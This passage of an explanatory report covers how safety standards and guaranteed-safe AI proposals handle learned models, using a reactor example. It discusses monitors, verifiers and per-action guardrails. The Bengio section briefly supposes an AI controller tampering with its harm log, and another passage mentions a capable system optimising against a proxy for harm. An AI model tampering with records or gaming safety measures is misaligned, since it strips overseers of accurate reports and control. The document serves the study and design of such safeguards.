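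Safety functions also need attention after start-up, when 12 of HSE's 34 incidents had their primary cause, 7 of them in changes after commissioning. Hodgins describes a common change that plants often make without review. Operators complain that a sensor's reading jumps about, and a technician adds damping, which smooths the signal by averaging it over time. Suppose the technician sets six seconds of damping on the reactor's pressure sensor. When the pressure rises at 1 bar per second, the reading trails by about 6 bar, so the trip comes at an actual pressure of about 46 bar and the valve shuts at about 51 bar, above what the vessel can withstand. The trip point in the SRS is still right, and the valve still closes in its four seconds. Hodgins says that plants manage changes to the logic unit strictly and changes to sensor settings much less so, and the simplest remedy is to put both under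 the same procedure, with a fresh check of the response time.

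## How do safety standards treat a function performed by a learned model?

Someone could identify and correct each of the faults described so far (a trip point of 47 bar, a missing ground wire, six seconds of damping). A learned model is harder to correct because its behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. It can give a wrong output even when its hardware is sound, its code is correct and nobody made a mistake that a reviewer could find.

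### A camera on the reactor

Suppose the reactor has a window, and in most upsets the mixture foams about a minute before the pressure rises. The owners mount a camera at the window and train a neural network, a model that computes its output from the picture and a very large number of adjustable weights. The training pictures come from past batches, and a chemist has labelled each one "normal" or "runaway". Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the chemist's labels. After that, the logic unit closes the feed valve whenever the network outputs "runaway".

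Nobody has written down for the network what a runaway looks like. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that the choice of training data and the formula that scores errors during training take the place of a specification. A reviewer can trace the 40 bar trip point from the hazard analysis to the SRS and on to a line of the program, but for the network there are no such statements to trace, only a collection of pictures.

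Engineers also can't change one behaviour of the network at a time. In ordinary safety software, they usually give each risk its own countermeasure and test it separately. If the network misses runaways behind a dirty window, engineers might add 500 pictures of dirty windows to the training data. Retraining changes weights that also affect the answers for clean windows, so the network may start to miss runaways it used to catch, and the engineers have to test everything again.

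### Which half does the error rate belong to?

The network's miss rate looks like an integrity figure, because it is the probability that the function isn't performed when a demand occurs. If the network misses one runaway in 500, that adds 0.002 to the 0.0044 from the hardware. The total, 0.0064, exceeds the target of 0.005, so the plant would have to test the hardware about every eight months instead of every year to meet it.

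But nothing has worn out, and the network has computed exactly what its weights determine. If it misses a picture today, it will miss the same picture tomorrow. It is like the 47 bar trip, which works on slow upsets and fails on fast ones. By this comparison, the misses fall under the functional requirements, as do the upsets that are too fast for the valve.

Under IEC 61508's definition, a miss also counts as a systematic failure. The usual defence against such failures is careful work, which helps here too, but even the best team will produce a network that misses some runaways, and the team won't know which ones.

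Whether a network's misses count against the function or its integrity depends on how engineers word the safety requirements specification (SRS). If the SRS requires the valve to close whenever the reaction runs away, every miss is a failure to perform the specified function, so the error rate belongs to integrity. If it requires the valve to close whenever the network's score exceeds 0.5, misses don't count as failures and are instead a weakness of the function. An engineer who chose the second wording could report excellent integrity for a network that misses half of all runaways. The first wording is better, though testers can then check the network only against a chemist's judgement of each picture.

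### Faults and insufficiencies in cars

Car makers have met this problem most often, because driver assistance depends on cameras and radar. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades functions by automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults, and ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies for systems with complex sensors. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with performance limitations and foreseeable misuse, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

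On the reactor, a broken camera cable would be a malfunction. If the camera works but low sunlight on the glass hides the foam, the intended function is insufficient. An operator hanging a coat over the window would be foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448 therefore treats the network's misses as a functional problem. It adds to the functional requirement a check that the function is good enough for the conditions it will meet, while the ASIL still governs faults. The 47 bar trip would also fail this check, although it contains no learned model.

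ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers still use ISO 26262 for conventional parts, such as a program that prepares the camera image, and write AI safety requirements for the learned part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of those requirements, which include the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of the input space, desired properties of the model, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article in Embedded Computing Design, adds that developers must manage the quality and origin of the training data and show that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

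So the functional requirement also describes the permitted inputs, and the case for integrity includes evidence from data and measured performance. For the reactor's camera, the input description might cover the lighting, the types of foam and how dirty the window may be.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that ISO/PAS 8800, unusually, may require developers to adjust the AI safety requirements if the model can't meet them. If a valve is too slow for a reactor, the engineers buy a faster one, because the reactor determines how fast the valve must be. But if a network misses a quarter of runaways when the window is dirty, the developers can limit the requirement to clean windows, which lowers the miss rate under the requirement. The reactor can still run away while the window is dirty, so the plant must either stop then or have other protection. A learned model's error rate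 is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the conditions it covers.

### What TR 5469 offers other industries

TR 5469 applies to any industry, and as a technical report it informs engineers but doesn't bind them. The committee sorts uses of AI by role, which it calls the usage level. The reactor examples are new:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | The network closes the feed valve |
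| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't decide | A model flags a pressure sensor that seems to be drifting |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A model proposes trip logic, which engineers install as ordinary code |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that can't decide | A model helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the trip is needed |
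| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A model on another computer schedules deliveries |

The committee also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose coefficients an engineer chose, with existing standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, and developers need additional methods for the rest. For Class III, the committee knew of no sufficient methods when it published the report. One system can contain several classes. For example, the code that multiplies the network's weights can be Class I and satisfy IEC 61508, while the weights are Class II or III. At every level except D, the model must stop learning before it enters service.

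For a Class II model, checks on the data serve many of the purposes that a written specification serves elsewhere. Developers check whether the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis, whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough varied examples, and whether the results stay stable when the input changes in ways that people would consider unimportant. For the reactor, the data need to include pictures of lost cooling and of excess feed, by day and by night, with different raw materials. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a model can't learn what isn't in the data. If the analysts overlooked a scenario, such as a stopped agitator, it will probably be missing from the training and test pictures, just as it would be missing from an ordinary SRS.

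A learned function can sometimes be specified precisely. Standards for detecting people near machines define detection by, for instance, how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. The committee contrasts these standards with the goal of detecting every pedestrian, which leaves open whether a person in a wheelchair counts. Engineers can test a pixel requirement whatever technology performs the detection, but they still have to show that the required number of pixels is enough to find a person.

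On integrity, the committee says engineers can't obtain a hard upper bound on the error rate, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. If the network misses 2 of 1,000 test runaways, the observed miss rate is 0.002, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.0063, which is more than the whole SIF is allowed.

That calculation also assumes 1,000 separate runaways. If the test set has 1,000 pictures from only 20 runaways, the engineers have in effect done 20 tests. Even if the network catches all 20, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 14%, which is too high for any SIL. Showing a miss rate below 0.005 takes about 600 runaways without a miss, and a reactor with one runaway every ten years would need 6,000 years to produce them. The engineers would have to get pictures from simulations or a pilot plant, and then show that they resemble pictures from the real reactor.

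The committee advises testing rare but serious conditions more often than they occur. Suppose the window is dirty in 1% of upsets and the network misses a quarter of those. These misses add 0.0025 to the overall miss rate, but 1,000 typical upsets include only about ten with a dirty window, too few to measure how often the network misses them. Engineers could test 500 upsets with a dirty window and 500 with a clean one, then weight the results back to 1% and 99%. Without the weighting, the miss rate in the test would be at least 12.5%, which is not the probability of failure on a real demand.

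The measured rate can go out of date even if nobody changes the network. TR 5469 calls a change in the inputs "data drift". A new lamp above the reactor might cause it. "Concept drift" is a change in the right answer for the same input. If the plant switches to a more reactive raw material, an amount of foam that used to be harmless may now indicate a runaway.

Nemko, a certification company, points out that TR 5469 has no quantitative mapping from AI to SILs. An engineer who has measured a network's miss rate as 0.004 therefore can't look up in TR 5469 what else the network needs for SIL 2.

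ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 is guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 gives examples of application. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft that still needed revision and approval when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI says the project is needed because the existing general standards don't fully cover safety-critical systems that use AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt them. Going by these scopes, TS 22440 will supplement the SIL and the functional requirement rather than replace them.

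### Can a learned model have a SIL?

A function performed by a learned model can need a SIL. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that analysts derive the SIL from the consequences of faulty behaviour and treat the control system as a black box, so the same methods apply if the system contains AI. The committee behind TR 5469 agrees that the required level of safety doesn't depend on the technology. If the owners replace the reactor's pressure sensor with a camera and a network, the SIF still needs a PFDavg of 0.005 or less. The difficulty is in determining what SIL designers can claim for a SIF that uses a learned model.

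IEC 61508 recommends techniques according to the integrity level claimed, and few of them suit a trained network. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that Part 3 of the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make correctness, predictability and testing harder to achieve. This probably overstates the rule. The 2010 table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among techniques for detecting and recovering from faults, so it doesn't settle whether a network may perform a safety function such as recognising a runaway. But it doesn't support using a network at SIL 2 either.

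*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposes combining the ordinary SIL with a rating of how complex the model's task is. Developers would choose their methods according to the result, called an "AI-SIL". The complexity rating depends on how varied the model's inputs are and how open-ended its outputs are. The reactor's camera would do fairly well on outputs, since there are only two, and worse on inputs, since pictures can vary in so many ways. The scheme gives developers a reason to simplify the task, for example by using ten temperature readings instead of a picture. But like the technique tables in IEC 61508, it grades the care people take and doesn't show what failure probability results.

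A measured error rate is most useful for functions that act rarely. For the reactor, the network needs to miss no more than a few runaways in a thousand, which a good classifier may achieve. Functions that act all the time have targets per hour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) puts ASIL D at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A car camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a network that gets one in 1,000 wrong makes 36 errors an hour. Most of them do no harm, because the next picture corrects them. The engineers need to know how often errors last long enough to cause a collision. They can't get that from the error rate per picture, because successive pictures are nearly alike and errors tend to occur in several pictures in a row.

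Railways don't currently use AI for tasks where high integrity is essential, such as detecting obstacles on the track, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### An ordinary trip around the network

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty if the network doesn't have to provide the protection. The simplest arrangement leaves the 40 bar trip as it is and lets the network close the feed valve early but never hold it open. If the network misses a runaway, the owners lose no protection they were counting on, because the pressure trip still meets its target alone. A false alarm interrupts some production. TR 5469 puts this use of AI at level C, which includes AI that adds risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical.

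A learned controller that runs the reactor is a harder case. Suppose it adjusts the feed and cooling to make more product, while the pressure trip keeps its own sensor, logic unit and valve. The controller needs no SIL, but it can undermine the trip's integrity requirement and its functional requirement:

- If it runs the reactor closer to the limit and causes an upset every two years instead of every ten, the permitted PFDavg falls from 0.005 to 0.001. The single channel, at 0.0044, would then allow about 0.0022 ruptures a year, more than four times what the owners tolerate.
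- If it keeps more unreacted material in the vessel because that raises output, the pressure may rise at 2 bar per second in an upset, which uses up the trip's whole margin.

The trip therefore protects against a learned controller only if the analysts have bounded what the controller can do to the reactor. The most convincing bounds are physical, such as a feed pump too small to build up a dangerous amount of material.

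The committee also describes a supervisor that restricts the controller to a safe range. Fixed limits on the controller's output are usually not enough, because the reactor doesn't respond at once: a feed rate that is harmless for a minute can be dangerous after an hour. Control engineers instead use barrier functions, which define a set of safe states that a conventional controller can always keep the system inside. Suppose every 1,000 kg of unreacted material allows the pressure to rise by 1 bar per second. With a valve that takes 5 seconds to close, the condition is

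pressure + 5 × (unreacted material ÷ 1,000) < 50

so the supervisor must act at 47.5 bar with 500 kg in the vessel, at 45 bar with 1,000 kg and at 40 bar with 2,000 kg. The guarantee is only as good as this equation, which is a very small world model in the sense of the guaranteed-safe AI proposals. If the true figure is 1.5 bar per second, the supervisor acts too late. If the engineers choose very cautious figures, the controller spends its time against the limit, and the plant gains little from having trained it.

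Conventional monitors are not available for some functions. A pressure sensor works for a reactor because the danger is pressure, which is easy to measure. A conventional monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to detect pedestrians itself, the task for which developers needed a learned model. The system must also be able to reach a safe state. Shutting off a reactor's feed nearly always makes it safer, but a car at speed needs time to stop, so its monitor has to act while stopping still helps.

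Developers sometimes train another model as the monitor, but the protection this adds depends on how independent the two models are. Two networks that receive images taken through the same dirty window will often miss the same runaway, even if different teams trained them. A network's own confidence score is also a poor warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests varying the sensors, the training data and the labelling rules. At the reactor, a thermometer would add more protection than a second network on the same camera.

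A human supervisor may not help either. In the committee's example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver hasn't noticed the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

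## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals specify, and what do they bound?

The supervisor that restrains the reactor's learned controller needs an equation for how fast the pressure can rise, a limit on the pressure, and a check of each command against both. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. It leaves open how developers build the AI system, because the guarantee comes from checking the system's behaviour against a model of its surroundings.

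They want such a guarantee because they don't trust testing alone. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing also gives a failure rate only under assumptions. In their example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is generous, since 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles, by the same arithmetic as for software tests. They add that the figure may stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A world model still relies on assumptions of this kind, but developers have to write them down.

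### The definition in words

Under Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which developers produce with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets three conditions:

- The specification encodes societal risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or something comparable.
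- The world model covers every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where that is feasible.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "societal risk criteria" to mean limits such as a societal risk curve, which gives the tolerable yearly frequency of accidents of each size. The reactor's owners have one point on such a curve, 0.0005 ruptures a year. A full curve might also allow a small leak once in ten years and a release that kills people outside the site once in a million years. Definition 3.1 gives no figures for AI and leaves them to a public process, in which regulators and outsiders can also challenge the developer's assumptions.

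The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model", just as the supervisor's protection depends on its equation for the pressure.

### The definition in symbols

An appendix restates all this as Definition B.1, which starts from a set of actions the AI system can take, a set of states the world can be in, and a set of observations the system can make. Four objects follow:

| Object | What goes in | What comes out |
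|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | Past observations and actions, and the latest observation | A probability for each possible next action |
| World model, m | A state and an action | A set of probability distributions over the next state and observation |
| Safety specification, ψ | A policy and a world model | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Verifier, V | A policy and a world model | A set of numbers from 0 to 1, which computes or estimates ψ |

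The policy is the AI system's behaviour. The reactor's learned controller might have a policy that raises the feed with probability 0.9 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.1 when the pressure is 35 bar and the cooling looks normal.

The world model returns a set of distributions because its builders often don't know the odds. Suppose the controller raises the feed at 35 bar. If the cooling pipes are clean, the pressure a minute later is 36 bar with probability 0.9 and 38 bar with probability 0.1. If the pipes are fouled, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Engineers with no basis for judging how fouled the pipes are can put both distributions in the set. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty that people can't express as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same method for people, whom nobody can model both accurately and intelligibly. The model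 lists the different ways an operator might behave, and the verifier has to confirm the specification for each of them.

The safety specification turns all this into one number. For the reactor, it could be the lowest probability, over all the distributions in the model, that the pressure stays below 50 bar for a year. Instead of a probability, the number could be 1 for a system that satisfies a rule and 0 for one that doesn't, or a score between the two. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out scores with no upper limit because an AI system that could never fully satisfy its specification would always have a reason to push for a higher score.

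The verifier often can't calculate the number exactly, so it returns a range. After an hour it might place the reactor's figure between 0.9990 and 0.9999, and after a night between 0.9996 and 0.9998. The definition allows a verifier that never finishes, provided its estimates keep getting more accurate. (The condition printed for this has the ranges growing with time. The symbol is presumably the wrong way round, since a more accurate range is a narrower one.)

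The AI system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". The owners tolerate 0.0005 ruptures a year, so their permissible set would run from 0.9995 to 1. After an hour of checking, the controller fails because part of the verifier's range is below 0.9995. The next morning it passes, although the controller itself hasn't changed.

Definition B.1 contains no rule for choosing the permissible set, so a developer who chose the whole range from 0 to 1 could satisfy its wording with any AI system. Only the requirement for societal risk criteria in Definition 3.1 excludes this, and it puts those criteria in the specification instead of the permissible set. The owners can put a criterion in either place. They can define ψ as the probability of staying below 50 bar and permit 0.9995 to 1, or define ψ as 1 when that probability is at least 0.9995 and 0 otherwise,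 and permit only 1. The same controllers pass either way, but in the second version the result doesn't show how much margin a controller has.

### What people can write in a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally, such as "the pressure stays below 50 bar". At level 4, the rule is in formal logic, but a neural network determines what some of its terms mean. For the reactor, the rule might be "no feed during a runaway", where the camera's network determines what counts as a runaway. The network's failures to detect a runaway would then be part of the specification.

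Safety is harder to specify for general-purpose systems. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm, and the world model has to predict what people do with the advice. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it.

The appendices include a starting definition of harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes for an operator run from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.8. The controller raises the feed, a seal leaks and the operator's outcome is 0.3. If the controller had held the feed steady, the outcome would have been 0.8, so raising the feed caused harm. Someone has to choose the default, and with a default of 0.2, raising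 the feed would not count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Which verifiers count as strong

Eleven levels of verifier, from 0 to 10, describe how much a guarantee is worth. The last column applies them to the reactor's controller:

| Level | Method | What the owners learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
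| 1–2 | Improvised tests, or a standard set of them | The controller passed these tests |
| 3–5 | Randomised tests, or tools that search for inputs that cause failure | The search found no failure |
| 6–7 | Sampling that would eventually cover every input if it ran for ever | No failure so far |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered | The risk that remains after a known amount of checking |
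| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure | The true probability, within the world model, is no higher than the stated figure |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same, and they can check it themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. Suppose a level 8 tool simulates upsets and tracks their combined probability. If it has found no rupture so far, and the upsets it has not simulated have a total probability of 0.0004 a year, then the probability of rupture is at most 0.0004 a year, which is within the owners' limit of 0.0005. A level 7 tool could run the same simulations and find no rupture, but it would give the owners no figure to compare with their limit.

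Level 9 includes complete proofs that the probability of failure is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 adds readability. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a formal proof doesn't need to be readable, because people can trust a long proof if they trust the program that checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

Definition 3.1 is looser than this ranking. It accepts an asymptotic guarantee, the kind that levels 6 and 7 provide, which holds in the limit of endless computation. Under a literal reading, an AI system could therefore meet the definition without a strong guarantee.

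Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong verification takes a lot of effort even for simple software. They hope AI systems will do most of the work of finding proofs. They suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only on a theorem prover, so that it never learns much about the outside world.

### A probability around a behaviour

One language that they suggest for specifications is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced it in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994) for requirements such as answering a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. A PCTL formula describes a behaviour and wraps a probability threshold around it. For the reactor's trip, starting when the pressure reaches 40 bar, a formula could be

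P≥0.995 [ F≤5 (feed valve shut) ]

This formula means "the probability is at least 0.995 that the feed valve is shut at some point within the next 5 seconds". The F stands for "finally", and the number beside it is the time allowed. The formula is either true or false in each state of a model, so the probability threshold is already part of the specification.

To check a formula, a program needs a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. The program works backwards from the outcome. Suppose the SIF has already failed with probability 0.0044 when the pressure reaches 40 bar, and works with probability 0.9956. A working SIF always shuts the valve within 5 seconds, so the probability of the behaviour in the formula is 0.9956, and the formula is true.

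The result can change if the engineers describe a different behaviour. Consider

P≤0.005 [ F≤60 (vessel ruptured) ]

or "the probability is at most 0.005 that the vessel ruptures within the next 60 seconds". Suppose that every failure of the SIF ends in rupture, and that one upset in 500 is too fast even for a working valve. The program assigns 1 to the state "SIF failed" and 0.002 to the state "SIF works". It then weights these by the chance of being in each state: 0.0044 × 1 + 0.9956 × 0.002 is about 0.0064. That exceeds 0.005, so the formula is false. Both formulas concern the same plant and allow the same probability of failure. The first counts only equipment that doesn't respond, and the second also counts upsets that the equipment can't stop.

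When the world model returns sets of distributions, the program has to do this for the least favourable distribution in each set. If fouled pipes make 1 upset in 100 too fast, the probability of rupture rises to about 0.014.

### Refusing actions one at a time

One approach in the family that Dalrymple and colleagues describe doesn't need a handwritten specification. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat harm as a variable that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Their guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action the AI system proposes, and refuses the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. Developers don't have to write a rule that defines harm, but they do need a source of data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work.

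The bound has to allow for not knowing which theory of the world is true. Suppose the controller proposes to raise the feed, and there are three theories of how the reactor will respond. The engineers began by treating them as equally likely, and the operating data have since shifted the credence toward one of them:

| Theory | Credence now | Chance of rupture if the feed rises |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling keeps up | 0.90 | 0.001 |
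| The cooling lags behind | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| The reaction runs away | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average chance of rupture, weighted by credence, is 0.0077, so a guardrail that uses the average with a threshold of 0.05 lets the controller go ahead. But if the third theory is true, the real chance is 0.5. The most cautious policy would be to always use the theory that predicts the most harm, but someone can nearly always invent a theory in which an action is disastrous.

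Bengio and colleagues therefore take the worst among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories by credence and keep each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, the second theory qualifies because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but the third does not because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is then 0.02, and the guardrail allows the action. With α at 0.005, the third theory also qualifies, so the bound is 0.5 and the guardrail blocks the action.

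The bound provably holds at every point in time with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is less than δ times the true theory's initial credence. In the example that credence is one third, so an α of 0.05 gives a guarantee of about 85% and an α of 0.005 gives about 98.5%. If the engineers left out the true theory, its initial credence was zero and the proof gives no guarantee.

A simpler result applies when the data are independent samples from an unchanging process. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of credence and harm, and after enough data the harm under that theory is at least as great as the true harm. In the example the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so it picks the runaway. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a controller that learns from its own choices doesn't produce independent samples.

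### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the AI agent starts by treating them all as equally likely. If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent tends to choose arms that it expects to pay well, so it is drawn toward the dangerous ones, as the reactor's controller is if it earns more by running near the pressure limit. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 turns each.

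For comparison, one "cheating" guardrail used the true probability of an explosion. With a low threshold, almost no agents died. With a threshold of 0.1, the death rate was high even with the true probabilities, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 0.1 risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

When α was close to 1, the guardrail with the plausible set rarely refused anything and agents often died. When α was close to 0, it refused almost everything, so agents seldom died but earned little. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

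The formal guarantee is hard to use even in this small world. Each list starts with a credence of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005. At that setting the guardrail would presumably reject nearly every action. At larger values of α, the bound held considerably more often in the experiment than the theory guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger, which is the error that matters most.

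A threshold per action is also hard to compare with a tolerable frequency per year. If the reactor's controller issues one command a minute, it issues 525,600 a year. Since every command might carry the maximum permitted risk, the owners would need a threshold of about one in a billion to keep ruptures within 0.0005 a year. In practice most commands would carry much less risk, but the owners would have to show that.

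Bengio and colleagues also consider what happens if the AI system can interfere with the record of harm. At the reactor, one theory might define harm as a pressure above 50 bar and another as a *logged* pressure above 50 bar. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. If the log fails, the logged data will fit the wrong theory better. Until then, a small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set, and the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the log if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

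The open problems include how to limit excessive caution, how to compute credences over realistic theories, and how to correct for errors in the neural network that would estimate the bound. Another is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit those errors.

### Bounding the world model's error

Another approach is to measure how well the world model fits while the system is running. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) outlines an agent that learns a world model and a policy together. At any time, its verifier could issue a certificate showing how well the policy satisfies the specification and how closely the model matches the environment.

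Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse, with the specification "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". The robot trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklift trucks that use the route. A verifier that checked only the specification would approve the shortcut, but one that also tracked the model's accuracy in each part of the warehouse would mark it as uncertified.

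Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. Earlier work by Delgrange and others has learned world models with a measurable error, but current estimates of that error are conservative. They also often assume that the agent keeps visiting the same places, although an agent tends to visit new ones as its behaviour improves.

### From gatekeeper to toolkit

The largest attempt to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, announced it in April 2024 with £59 million and with Dalrymple as director. Its centrepiece was to be a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI systems before they act. According to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), the standard was a probabilistic guarantee that a particular action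 will cause no harm. ARIA compared its aim with the guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme funded a mathematical toolkit, machine learning that would use it, and applications. Nine British teams worked on applications, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One checks AI-run business processes with PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models of the kind PCTL uses. The other is writing safety specifications for learned controllers that would coordinate car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on the power grid. Its researchers say network operators have not adopted such controllers because nobody can guarantee their safety.

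ARIA has since changed course twice. It first stopped the competition for £18 million of machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had come to expect ordinary AI progress to soon supply most of the abilities the money was meant to develop. The money went to the toolkit instead. ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although existing projects continue to their planned end.

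The programme made the second change because it had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events have disproved this, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. This matters for the gatekeeper, which protects only against systems that have to pass through it. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on such a workflow has become less likely. Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser, warned in January 2026 that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, and advised concentrating on controlling and reducing the harm, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

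The thesis still describes specifications much as Dalrymple and colleagues do, as either claims in probabilistic temporal logic (the family that includes PCTL) or questions about what would otherwise have happened. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

A limit on added risk depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the reactor's old control system in charge, with 0.0005 ruptures a year, a limit of 0.0001 on the added risk allows 0.0006 ruptures a year in total. If it means leaving the reactor with no control at all, almost any controller passes, because an uncontrolled reactor soon runs away. Doing nothing can also be the dangerous choice, as in Kletz's example of a computer that left everything as it was after a fault alarm and let a reactor overheat.

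For now, the programme seeks proofs about software. On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of the components' main security properties. The teams state which attacks they assume and work in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each component. Ammann cites as a precedent the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

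A proof of this kind is a level 9 guarantee. It shows that a stated attack can't succeed within the model, and it doesn't include a frequency of harm. Numerical bounds on physical risk would come from the applications in energy, transport and medical devices, which Ammann still plans to reach as the tools mature. The thesis describes such a system as a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee covers all three together. The programme is due to end in 2027.

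### Behaviours that developers must rule out

Russell told reporters in Hong Kong that a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in so many ways that "you can't easily write down what it ...". He proposes writing down some things that the system must definitely not do, which he calls behavioural red lines, instead of a complete specification (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). An example would be a rule that an AI system never breaks into another computer.

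The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes limits on AI behaviour from limits on how people use AI. Governments usually enforce limits on use by punishing violations afterwards. For behaviour, they can also impose design requirements before a system is released. Russell argued for such requirements in a statement to the US Senate, where he put the onus on developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. His 2024 paper with Dalrymple and others likewise calls for evidence that justifies "high confidence" in the safety of systems above some threshold of risk or capability, but it gives no figure for that confidence.

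Under Definition B.1, a red line is a specification whose value is the probability that the AI system never does the forbidden thing. The permissible set determines how close to 1 that probability must be. Most red lines would be at level 3 because they are handwritten rules about limited properties. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples they consider feasible soon, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

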